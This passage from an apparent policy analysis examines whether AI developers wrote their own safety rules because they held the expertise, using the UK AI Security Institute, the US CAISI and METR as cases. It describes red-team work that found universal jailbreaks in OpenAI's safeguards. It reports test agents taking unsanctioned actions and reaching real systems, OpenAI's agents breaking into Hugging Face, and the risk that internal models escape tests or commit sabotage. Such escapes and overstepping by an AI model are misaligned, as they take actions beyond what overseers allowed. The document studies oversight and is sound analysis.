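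Most companies with models and experts wrote no safety framework until governments had organised a public pledge. This does not refute the expertise explanation, but it shows how little that explanation accounts for. The founders' fears explain more about who went first, particularly at Anthropic. They do not explain why xAI was not among the first, since its founder, Elon Musk, had warned for years that AI could destroy humanity.

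## The UK AI Security Institute: staff, pay, computing and access

In 2023 the British government began to acquire knowledge of the threats, people able to test unreleased models, and access to those models. According to the expertise explanation, only developers had these things. The government created UK AISI, which is the best available test of whether a government can build this expertise and whether it starts writing rules once it has.

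### From taskforce to institute

The developers helped prompt the institute's creation. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces it to a 2023 meeting at Downing Street between Sunak and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak recalled that the pace of development had surprised even them. The government set up a Frontier AI Taskforce, which became the AI Safety Institute at the Bletchley Park summit that November. The AI Security Institute's *Careers* page says the institute was created because technical expertise was needed "in the heart of government".

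The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. In *Letter AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) told a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks with security implications, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse.

The institute's leaders have come from intelligence services and AI companies. Adam Beaumont, the interim director in May 2026, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, had led the governance team at OpenAI. The institute therefore had people on its staff who understood the threats and people who understood the models. Developers had combined the same expertise by hiring contractors.

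### Money and staff

The AI Security Institute's *About* page lists funding of £66m per financial year and more than 100 technical staff. In May 2026 The New York Times reported £360m in government backing, enough for about five and a half years at that rate, and roughly 100 employees. The institute also employs policy and operations staff, so the two staff figures don't quite agree, but both suggest a technical team of around 100.

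The institute's yearly budget had probably changed little by November 2026. That month, an Associated Press report published by WSOC-TV as *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* put CAISI's funding at about $10m a year, one-eighth of the British institute's. That implies a British budget of about $80m, or £60m.

The government promised the institute an additional £120m in its October 2026 budget package, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. If the money is spread over three years, it would raise the institute's yearly funding from £66m to £106m. techUK, the technology industry's British trade body, had asked for more funding for the institute, and its *Budget Bytes* (2026) called the increase "a welcome win". This doesn't show what companies think about regulation, because those that want to keep control of the rules could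 still support a well-funded tester.

It is fairer to compare the institute with developers' teams that do the same job than with the whole of OpenAI or Anthropic, because developers use much of their staff and computing to build and sell models. The institute's Misuse Red Team attacks the safeguards on frontier models and builds tools to automate the attacks. Developers have their own staff attacking the same safeguards.

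OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) mentions more than 5,000 hours of testing, in three campaigns, on the company's safeguards against biological misuse. That is roughly a year's work for three full-time employees, at about 1,700 hours each. With a hundred technical staff, the institute could match those campaigns using about 3% of their time. The 5,000 hours appear to include work by outside testers, and probably leave out the work of the engineers who built and repaired the safeguards. Even so, a government could easily carry out testing on this scale.

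Many of the institute's experts learned their skills at the developers. Its technical staff include former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist for several years, had led teams in the industry. It is partly true, as a defender of the expertise explanation could say, that Britain hired the developers' expertise because it had none of its own. But the hiring also shows that expertise could move to government, since companies can't stop their researchers from taking jobs there, even though they can stop outsiders from using their unreleased models.

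### Pay and where the specialists work

The AI Security Institute's *Misuse Red Team* (2026), a job advertisement with a deadline of 30 September, offered most recruits between £65,000 and £145,000. At the top level, this consists of a base salary of £74,605 and a technical allowance of £70,395. The allowance makes up roughly 40% to 50% of the total at every level. The institute also pays 28.97% of the base salary into a pension, about £21,600 a year at the top level. The role is outside the government's usual pay framework for digital specialists, which suggests that ordinary civil service pay would not have attracted enough of them.

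Even with the allowance, the institute pays much less than AI companies. The New York Times reported that many staff had turned down multimillion-dollar packages from those companies. A $2m package would be about ten times the institute's top salary of £145,000 (about $195,000). Some staff described their time at the institute as a "tour of duty". Its chair, Ian Hogarth, had been an early investor in Anthropic and, after joining the institute, sold his stake to avoid a conflict of interest. Anthropic's value has since risen from about $4bn at the start of 2023 to a possible $900bn.

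The pay gap matters less for experts outside machine learning. A full-time employee on £145,000 earns about $110 an hour, slightly more than most of the outside specialists who spoke to the Financial Times had earned for testing GPT-4. The British government could therefore pay biologists and security specialists at rates similar to OpenAI's, but it had to attract machine-learning researchers with something other than money.

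The institute offers staff early access to several companies' models, freedom to publish and influence on policy. Xander Davies, a 25-year-old American computer scientist who helps lead the red team, chose it over a technology job in San Francisco. Keeping such people may be harder than attracting them. By late 2026 the institute's website listed Irving and Yarin Gal, a research director, as former leaders. The institute advertised no technical vacancies at the time, which could mean it had filled its posts or was between rounds of hiring.

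Kevin Frazier of the Cato Institute, speaking about the United States, told Axios that less than 1% of people with AI doctorates go into government. That figure doesn't show how many a government could recruit if it tried. A testing body needs perhaps a hundred technical specialists, so it doesn't have to attract a large share of each year's graduates.

The institute also recruits from abroad, and can hire people of almost any nationality for technical roles and sponsor their visas. Security vetting is a greater obstacle, because two of the common levels of clearance usually require at least two years of recent residence in Britain, and the highest usually requires ten. A newly arrived specialist can start attacking a model's safeguards straight away but may have to wait years to see the most secret information about threats. As with the nuclear tests in the United States, the people who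 know most about the models may not be allowed to know what makes an answer dangerous.

### Computing

UK AISI has priority access to more than £1.5bn of public computing, in the national AI Research Resource and the government's programme to build a much faster supercomputer. This is the value of shared facilities, not the institute's own budget or its annual use. The institute can still call on more computing than most outside testers. Testing also takes far less computing than training a frontier model, because the tester only has to run a finished model many times.

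Computing could become a bigger problem as developers use AI to do more of their own research. On 30 November 2026 the institute published a warning from its directors, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). According to a summary by Inc. Russia (2026), OpenAI's researchers each direct AI agents that do the equivalent of almost six eight-hour days of work every day, up from about half a day at the start of the year. At OpenAI's public prices, the agents' work in September would have cost about twice as much as the researchers' pay, excluding shares.

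If the institute's 100 technical staff earned £105,000 on average, the middle of the advertised range, and used agents in the same proportion to their pay as OpenAI's researchers, the agents would cost £21m a year, about a third of a £66m budget. Matching OpenAI's use per person would cost even more, since OpenAI almost certainly pays its researchers more. The figures cover research in general rather than safety testing, but they suggest that the institute could keep its staff and still fall behind.

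Accepting help from the developers is one way to limit the cost. techUK reported that the October budget package included £165m for a separate National AI Biosecurity Initiative, to which OpenAI and Anthropic are contributing up to £200m in model credits and access. The credits probably cost the companies less than their face value, but a public programme that depends on the credits would find it harder to do without those two companies.

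### How access grew

The House of Commons science committee found in 2024 that the new institute had been unable to get some developers' models for pre-release tests, despite the Bletchley Park agreement on such testing (summarised in Rowe, *MPs on AI*). The committee wanted the next government to name any company that had refused. The agreement was voluntary, so public embarrassment was the main sanction available.

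The AI minister, Narayan (2025), said in the parliamentary answer *Artificial Intelligence* that the institute had tested more than 30 models by October 2025. Some of those tests took place after release, so the total is weak evidence of early access. In January 2026 an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given the institute the same access as Google DeepMind had for Gemini 3. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied that the government did not give "a running commentary" on such tests. A company can therefore withhold its models from the institute without public embarrassment.

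The institute's best-documented access is to OpenAI's systems. From May 2025 it tested the company's protections against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent, which can carry out tasks on a computer, and in GPT-5. OpenAI supplied unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, its internal policy guidance and versions of its models with certain guardrails removed. It also showed the testers the reasoning text of the AI systems that monitor users' conversations, and switched off individual protections to let them test the others separately. ARC had received far less access for its testing of GPT-4 two years earlier. The institute's access resembled an employee's, but only for this set of safeguards.

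In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it withheld from the public because of its ability to find and exploit software weaknesses. UK AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive it for safety tests, and published findings six days after the announcement. In June a minister told the House of Lords that the institute had been one of a handful of organisations with access to both Mythos and Fable before their release (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

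### Weaknesses that OpenAI repaired

When testing OpenAI's biological safeguards, the institute looked for universal jailbreaks. A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to answer a request it should refuse, and a universal one works on many different requests. Universal jailbreaks are especially dangerous because an attacker who has found one does not have to start again for each question.

The testers attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and the testers attacked it again. The two teams met about once a week. The institute produced more than a dozen detailed reports of vulnerabilities, and OpenAI responded by changing its product, correcting how it enforced its policies or training its monitoring systems further. One group of vulnerabilities let harmful material pass into or out of the product without triggering the moderation system, and OpenAI fixed them by changing the product's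 configuration.

Towards the end, the testers could still find universal jailbreaks, but only by using sophisticated techniques and triggering many alarms. A real attacker who did the same would probably have lost their account before finishing. OpenAI reported that the institute thought the collaboration had substantially strengthened the safeguards.

OpenAI wrote this account and has an interest in describing its repairs as successful. Its admission that outsiders found more than a dozen problems is more credible because it is less flattering. OpenAI also called its government partners' expertise critical to the work. By 2025, a developer was relying on a government's experts to find flaws in its own product, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that only developers had staff able to do the testing.

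OpenAI chose the standard, though. The institute's testers looked for biological misuse "as defined by OpenAI's policies". They could tell OpenAI that a safeguard failed to stop a forbidden answer, but OpenAI decided which answers to forbid and how much protection was enough before release.

The New York Times reported that the institute had found major safety gaps in every leading model it tested, including Claude and Gemini. Its red team got hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, described the institute's role as assessing safeguards and suggesting mitigations, which the developer may accept or reject.

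### The 32-step network attack

The institute also measures what models can do in a cyberattack. One of its tests is a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which would usually take a skilled human hacker 20 hours. In spring 2026 the institute found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete the attack much faster.

A long sequence is a demanding test because small failure rates compound. If an attacker has a 90% chance of success at each step and can't retry, the chance of completing all 32 is 0.9<sup>32</sup>, or about 3%. At 98% per step, it is about 52%, though a test of single steps would show only the rise from 90% to 98%. Models can often recover from a mistake, so real results don't follow this formula exactly, but a modest improvement in reliability can still turn an attack that almost always fails into one that often succeeds.

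The effects of this result are harder to trace than the repairs at OpenAI. Security experts widely cited the institute's findings on Mythos. On 15 April the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, warned business leaders in an open letter that the cyber threats they faced were changing, according to Computer Weekly's *UK businesses must face up to AI threat, says government*. The debut of Mythos prompted the letter. The institute's tests may also have influenced it, but the timing alone does not prove this.

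The institute has given the British government the developers' ability to measure dangerous models, but it has had trouble containing those models during tests. In 122 test runs between 25 and 28 July 2026, it recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by agents running on Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* reported that agents reached real systems, although the institute identified no harm. Anthropic's and OpenAI's cyber tests had gone wrong in a similar way that year.

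### What the institute cannot see

The New York Times reported that the institute's researchers do not receive information about how the leading models are trained and created. The institute claims "privileged access" to companies' approaches to development. Both could be true if developers explain their general methods but withhold training data and technical details.

This information helps testers decide where to look. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, argues in its critique of voluntary testing, *Safety first?*, that it is very hard to assess whether a model has unforeseen dangerous capabilities without knowing what is in its training data. For example, a tester who knew that a developer had included a large collection of virology papers could prepare harder questions on virology. The argument is weaker for dangers that testers already expect, because they can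 measure those directly.

The institute may also learn about a model too late. De Zoete and Burnikell warned that companies increasingly use their most powerful models internally for months before public release and may never release some of them. Pre-release access does little to help if it begins only a few weeks before release. An internal model could help to build its successor, or escape from a test, before the institute has seen it.

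Outsiders in turn have difficulty checking the institute, because it shares much of its research only with certain companies and government agencies. Keeping a working jailbreak private is reasonable, but restricting the research also makes it hard to judge how often developers act on the institute's advice. Parliament has had trouble reaching the institute too. In September 2026 the chair of the House of Commons business committee complained that the committee's request for a meeting had gone unconfirmed for almost two months (Byrne, 2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*).

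### Dependence on goodwill

UK AISI cannot block a release or order a company to hand over a model. This invites the objection that it depends on the companies' goodwill and will lose access as soon as its findings become inconvenient. *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance*, from an expert meeting organised by the British defence think tank RUSI, takes a similar view of outside testing in general. It describes access as fragmented and largely dependent on private companies, with no shared definition of what testers need.

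The institute's record is better than the objection suggests. It has reported serious weaknesses in the leading models for years, and developers have continued to give it new models. They benefit from expert testing and can repair faults before attackers find them. They would have less reason to cooperate if a finding could delay a profitable release. The institute has never had the power to block a release, so its good relations with developers are weak evidence of how they would treat a regulator.

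The companies were only part of the reason access broke down in September 2026. Anthropic did not give the institute Claude Mythos 5.1 to test before release. This was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of such tests, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Anthropic said the model was available only to a set of American organisations, but that did not fully explain the decision. The institute had been able to test the earlier Mythos 5 under a similar restriction, as Ticong's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* pointed out.

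On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the White House had asked both companies not to share the models with the institute until American authorities had tested them. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

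A senior American official said this had been the policy for every new frontier model. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* also quotes a letter to MPs in which de Zoete said the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. If the official was right, American reviewers must have finished reviewing Astra first.

The White House restored the UK's access to new models in October after lobbying by the minister, Narayan, according to a Telegraph report cited in LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. The institute's staff, budget and skills had not changed in those weeks. Its ability to test the models depended on a political decision in Washington.

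This partly supports the first premise of the expertise explanation, because outsiders still need somebody's permission to see an unreleased model. Britain is in a weak position because its institute relies on American companies for many of the most capable models. But the episode also shows that a government with authority over the developers can influence who sees their models. If the White House can ask companies to keep a model from a foreign tester, it can also ask them to give it to a domestic one. The developers' exclusive access is therefore not a lasting reason for them to write the rules.

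### Expertise without a rule

The timing of Britain's advice on thresholds does not match the growth in its access to models. The government published its guide to safety frameworks in October 2023, before the institute existed under that name and before it had tested its first 30 models. Three years later the institute had about 100 technical staff and had seen several of the most capable models before release, but testing was still voluntary. If a lack of expertise had been the main obstacle, the government should have written more rules as its expertise grew.

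The European Union and California legislated in the same three years, which weakens the defence that Britain had too little time to build an institute and then pass a law. The British government also gave other reasons for holding back. In his April 2026 answer, Narayan said that the government wanted existing regulators to oversee the vast majority of AI systems at the point of use, and that the institute's job was to build evidence for government decisions. A regulator at the point of use might oversee an AI tool in a hospital, but no British body had the task of deciding whether a developer should release a model that can help attack computer networks.

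The security incidents of summer 2026 put this policy under pressure. In August, Narayan defended the voluntary system but declined to rule out making pre-release tests a legal requirement. In a letter published by UK Parliament, the chair of the science committee asked whether voluntary commitments were still enough after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

In their November letter, de Zoete and Burnikell wrote that "current safety techniques have significant limitations" (quoted in The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). They also pointed out that developers decide how much danger is acceptable in their own products, and that outsiders often cannot check whether they keep to that limit. Much of the evidence in the letter came from the developers' internal measurements, which the institute could not fully verify.

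The directors promised draft standards within weeks, covering the monitoring of frontier models, transparency about automated research and the management of risk. This is the strongest evidence from Britain for the expertise explanation, because an outside body was preparing to say how developers should behave after gaining access and staff. But the standards were to be voluntary, and the government's announcement of the same day, *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), presented them as a basis for international discussion. Burnham asked the companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation, but he did not announce a law requiring them to accept it.

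## The US testing centre: access without authority

CAISI tests AI models for the US government, which, unlike Britain's, has legal power over the companies that build most of the leading models. If the expertise explanation is right, CAISI should have gained influence over the rules as it gained access to unreleased models. By May 2026 it had agreements with five developers. In June the government restricted two of Anthropic's models, but CAISI's tests seem to have had little influence on that decision.

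### Five voluntary agreements

The Biden administration set up the centre in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. In August 2024 it signed memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic that provided for access to each company's major new models before and after release, joint research on measuring and reducing risks, and feedback on possible safety improvements (NIST, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*). The memoranda were not legally binding (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*).

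Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave the centre its present role in June 2025, when he removed "safety" from its name. According to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches ‘Safety’ in AISI Rebrand*, CAISI was to arrange voluntary agreements with developers, help industry write voluntary standards, lead unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and defend American companies against burdensome regulation abroad. None of these tasks involved deciding which models a company could release, or how dangerous a model could be before it needed stronger safeguards.

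On 5 May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined the arrangement, and CAISI said it had renegotiated its older agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models. That is about two a month since the first agreements, although the total appears to include tests after release. Developers often supplied models with safeguards reduced or removed. Specialists from other agencies could take part, and the agreements allowed testing in classified environments. NIST did not say how many evaluations were classified.

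CAISI therefore had much of the access that outsiders lacked, according to the expertise explanation, but the companies could withdraw at any time. The Next Web's *Five AI labs now let the US government test their models* notes that no law required them to submit a model, and that CAISI could not demand documents or delay a release. A company that found a dangerous ability in its own model could legally release the model without showing it to CAISI.

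### Money and people

Published figures for CAISI's budget differ mainly because some include a loan. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) gives $10m a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (July 2026) gives about $15m, adding half of a $10m government loan, spread over two years, to the same $10m from Congress. It says the British institute has almost six times as much. UK AISI's £66m is worth roughly $89m, which is almost six times $15m but almost nine times $10m, so the Associated Press probably used a slightly lower British figure.

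CAISI's headcount is less certain, and NIST gave no figure when it announced the May agreements. The Next Web puts it at fewer than 200 in one place and "200-odd" in another, without a source. Transformer reports that UK AISI has more than three times CAISI's staff. If UK AISI has roughly 100 employees, CAISI has about 30, or somewhat more if the UK figure excludes policy and operations staff. The lower estimate fits the budget better. With 200 people, CAISI would have only $50,000 to $75,000 per person before computing costs, so other agencies would have to be paying many of their salaries.

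CAISI has a team of only 30, but Transformer describes its technical staff as among the strongest in Washington. Its head of AI safety is Paul Christiano, the founder of ARC, who helped design the developers' own rules. It is therefore hard to argue that the US government had nobody who could draft a capability threshold.

The government also turned some expertise away. Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, became CAISI's director in April 2026, but the White House pushed him out four days later. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* cites a Washington Post report that officials were concerned about his ties to Anthropic, which was then in a dispute with the administration over military uses of Claude. A tester's ties to a company whose models he will test are a reasonable concern. But Burns had given up his Anthropic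 shares and moved across the country for the job, and his dismissal may have led other specialists to think a similar sacrifice could be wasted. His successor, Chris Fall, had served in the Energy Department during Trump's first term.

Congress could have paid for a larger centre. Transformer reports that a draft bill, the Great American AI Act, would have authorised $100m for CAISI. Members of the House science committee tried to add more money to a separate bill, but a procedural rule limited them to the $20m that another committee had set. CAISI was small because of political decisions about money and appointments, and the developers' control of their models had little to do with it.

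### An order that gave the threshold to the NSA

In late May 2026 the White House prepared an executive order on testing frontier models and invited AI executives to the signing. It cancelled the ceremony after an overnight campaign by opponents including Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, the administration's former AI adviser. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, reports that President Trump said he did not want a regulatory "blocker" to reduce the American lead over China. Trump signed a slightly different order on 2 June.

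The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several agencies 60 days to create a classified process for measuring models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence and protects secret government networks, decides which models qualify. The agencies must consult the Commerce Secretary through the head of NIST, but the order does not mention CAISI.

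Here the American government assigned the job of choosing a capability threshold to somebody other than the developers. The expertise explanation predicts something like this, since the job went to an agency with deep knowledge of cyberattacks once models had become good at them. However, a developer takes on no new duty when its model crosses the threshold. The developer may ask the government whether the model qualifies, and may then offer officials access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The threshold also covers only cyberattacks, so developers kept their own thresholds for biological weapons.

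The 30-day access period was a political compromise. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, says that the May draft allowed up to 90 days and that some industry officials wanted 14. The industry therefore won a large reduction. Thirty days is about 21 working days, just over the 20 in the European Union's code, while 14 days is only ten. Testers can advise on how long an evaluation takes, but they have no special authority on how long a company should wait to sell its product.

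About a week after the signing, the administration told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while agencies put the order into effect. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report, attributes the instruction to officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. White House officials had already made CAISI take down its announcement of the May agreements. Some people in the administration were annoyed with Cairncross because they thought the order had created a new group to do CAISI's work.

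The risk of helping attackers would justify withholding parts of a report on cyber abilities. It is a weaker reason for stopping all publication by a civilian body that also tested for other risks. According to the Associated Press, CAISI had not resumed publishing by November, five months later.

### Export controls on Mythos and Fable

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026, a version of Claude Mythos 5 with safeguards meant to stop people from using its hacking abilities. Within days a researcher at Amazon reported a possible jailbreak, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the concern to the administration, according to Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026). Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026) traces the whole episode to a phone call from Jassy, while Reuters' *Amazon voiced concerns about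 Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown* describes him as one of several technology leaders who raised security risks.

On 12 June Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreigner access to either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. The order covered allied countries and even Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not reliably separate its users by nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

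The administration and people close to events gave several reasons:

- Lutnick's letter cited a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, as The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reported.
- Anthropic said that officials had told it about a way to get round Fable 5's safeguard against finding software weaknesses.
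- A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to these concerns, according to Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.
- A report with a single source claimed that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, notes that Anthropic said the government had never raised this.

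Lutnick named the danger but gave no evidence that the restrictions were necessary, as The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* observed.

CAISI could have helped most with the alleged jailbreak. Anthropic argued that the bypass revealed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find. A tester can check that claim by comparing how Fable 5 and its competitors respond to the same prompts. At least one security researcher who had seen the Amazon work called it defensive research and disputed that it was a jailbreak. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. The other reasons for the restrictions were less suited to testing. American intelligence agencies would have to assess whether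 a foreign intelligence service will try to obtain a model, and deciding whether Anthropic behaved recklessly means judging its conduct.

The government seems to have consulted its experts. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it. Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested the model days before Anthropic took it offline, and that somebody briefed Fall on what it could do. But the evaluations appear to have had little effect on the decision, which Transformer describes as the outcome of a struggle among people the president listens to, including Sacks, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff. Transformer favours a stronger CAISI and relies partly on anonymous sources, but its account is consistent with the order of events. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic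 and administration officials on Monday 15 June, three days after Lutnick sent the letter.

CAISI may also have missed the jailbreak in its earlier tests, which would be a good reason for officials to look again. A government that hears of a serious weakness in a widely used product may need to act before its testers have finished. That defence would be stronger if the order had been narrower. Jimmy Goodrich, a specialist at the University of California's Institute for Global Conflict and Cooperation, told Reuters the order was "not well thought-out" because it stopped even Anthropic's Canadian and British employees from doing research.

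The legal basis was also new, as the department had never before treated access to an AI model as an export. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by lawyers, explains that the letter relied on a 2018 law on emerging technologies and a rule about exports that could reach foreign military intelligence. Customers normally send requests to a model on servers the company owns or rents, and never receive a copy. Export specialists told Reuters that the regulations do not control this kind of remote access, and questioned whether the department had the authority to act.

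Lutnick partly relaxed the restrictions in a letter on 26 June. He wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5, and he exempted Anthropic's foreign employees, but he left the controls on Fable 5 unchanged. Bessent and Wiles had pressed the Commerce Department to restore access, according to Transformer. On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models after reviewing the security concerns (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). CAISI is part of the department and may well have contributed to the review, but without a published assessment outsiders cannot tell whether the models had become safer in those 18 days.

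The episode is strong evidence that governments don't need the developers' knowledge to impose a rule. The government took two of the most capable models off the market without publishing a test result, setting a capability threshold or passing a new law. Ten days earlier, Trump had signed an order stating that nothing in its section on frontier models authorised mandatory licensing. Lutnick relied on export law instead. Hoefer warns that a series of such decisions can begin to function as a rule, even though nobody has written it down as one or had the chance to comment on it.

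A defender of the expertise explanation could argue that the order shows what happens when non-experts make the rules, since it was too broad for its purpose, had doubtful legal authority, and the government withdrew it within three weeks. That is a fair criticism of the decision, but it doesn't show that only developers could have made a better one. CAISI had tested the model and worked for Lutnick, the secretary who signed the letter, but no procedure required him to ask for its findings first.

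### Closer to the White House

The agencies finished the voluntary testing framework in August, but CBS News reported on 10 September that the White House had still not published it. Developers that take part presumably know its requirements. Critics could read the developers' own frameworks, but the public cannot check this one to see how dangerous a model must be before the NSA designates it.

CAISI lost its second director of the year that summer. Fall resigned about three months after taking the job, and the Commerce Department gave no reason, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026). Arvind Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, became acting director while still running the office that oversees the centre. In August members of Congress began asking why CAISI had stopped publishing.

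In the autumn the centre was renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reported on 12 October that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser. A White House official gave difficulty coordinating with the Commerce Department as the reason. Two former officials told the Associated Press that by November the White House had asked CAISI officials to report informally to one of its offices.

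Critics worry that political staff could change or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others think access to the president's advisers could bring CAISI more influence and money. The June events give both sides some support. CAISI's results had little effect when its staff were far from the people deciding about Fable 5, so moving closer could help. But an informal arrangement leaves no public record of what the testers advised, so outsiders could not find out whether officials had followed the advice.

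### What the access achieved

NIST says the agreements encourage voluntary improvements to products and give the government a clear understanding of what AI can do. Both claims are plausible, since a team that has tested dozens of models, some without safeguards, must have learned a good deal about them. Even if that knowledge is never published, officials could use it to protect government networks or judge how American models compare with Chinese ones.

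Evidence that CAISI changed the developers' behaviour is harder to find. Transformer points out that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found, but none from CAISI. The companies may have left out CAISI findings that were classified or too sensitive to print. UK AISI could not block a release either, but it could publish its results. Publication lets a tester without legal authority put pressure on a company through its customers, the press and legislators. CAISI lost that influence in June.

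The developers did not push for the silence. OpenAI spoke to administration officials about preserving CAISI's power and publicly asked for the centre to have more resources and responsibilities, but still wanted developers to make the release decisions. The Next Web interprets the voluntary agreements as a way for companies to show cooperation before Congress requires it, but companies also benefit from the testing.

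CAISI's history better fits the view that developers wrote the rules because no agency had the task. Nobody at the centre had the job of setting a limit, however much the staff learned from the models. The AI Security and Innovation Act, the bill with the $20m ceiling, would give CAISI's existing work a permanent legal basis. Such a basis might have made it harder for the White House to remove a director or stop the centre's reports. The Great American AI Act would also have CAISI license independent auditors and would require frontier developers to have one, but a developer could still ignore the auditor's recommendations.

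## METR and other external evaluators: from short tests to desks inside the companies

External evaluators are organisations outside both government and the developers that test models or review a developer's safety practices. They have no legal powers, so they see only what a developer agrees to show them. The best known is METR, the former ARC team, which became a separate nonprofit in December 2023. Over the next three years it went from testing single models for a few weeks to having staff at desks inside Anthropic. If the rules are written by whoever has the expertise, METR should have gained influence over them during that time.

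### Two or three weeks with one model

METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 12 reports on models from 2024 and 2025. METR wrote nine of them in partnership with OpenAI or Anthropic. The other three covered models from two Chinese families, DeepSeek and Qwen. METR tested these without involving the developers, whose permission it didn't need because the models were already public.

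In a 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI said the longest continuous access any outside tester had to its o3 model before release was between two and three weeks. It said testers received both early versions and the versions it was about to launch, and that at least one tester received a version without refusals or filters. ARC, by contrast, had never tested the final version of GPT-4. In the same survey, xAI said it had commissioned no outside tests before release. Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer, reported access of more than three weeks but would not name its testers.

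Evaluators could publish what they liked about a model once it was released, but they needed OpenAI's approval to publish results from pre-release tests. The contract excerpts in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) treat an unreleased model's outputs as confidential and require written approval before an evaluator publishes anything. OpenAI said it reviewed reports to protect confidential information and check facts. These are reasonable aims, but such a contract also lets a company block an accurate report that embarrasses it, without the public knowing the report existed.

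Before releasing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, OpenAI trained it further to find out how dangerous a malicious user could make it. OpenAI asked outsiders to review this work instead of repeating it, because few organisations other than the largest developers had the necessary computing infrastructure and skills. This supports the premise that only developers had staff able to do the testing. However, OpenAI changed the experiment on the reviewers' advice, so the reviewers understood it well enough to improve it even if they could not run it themselves.

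### Inside four companies

In October 2025 METR moved from testing models to reviewing a developer's reasoning. Anthropic had written a report on the risk that its models would commit sabotage. METR (2025) received an unredacted copy and a draft of an internal review by an Anthropic team. Anthropic also answered written questions and let METR interview key employees.

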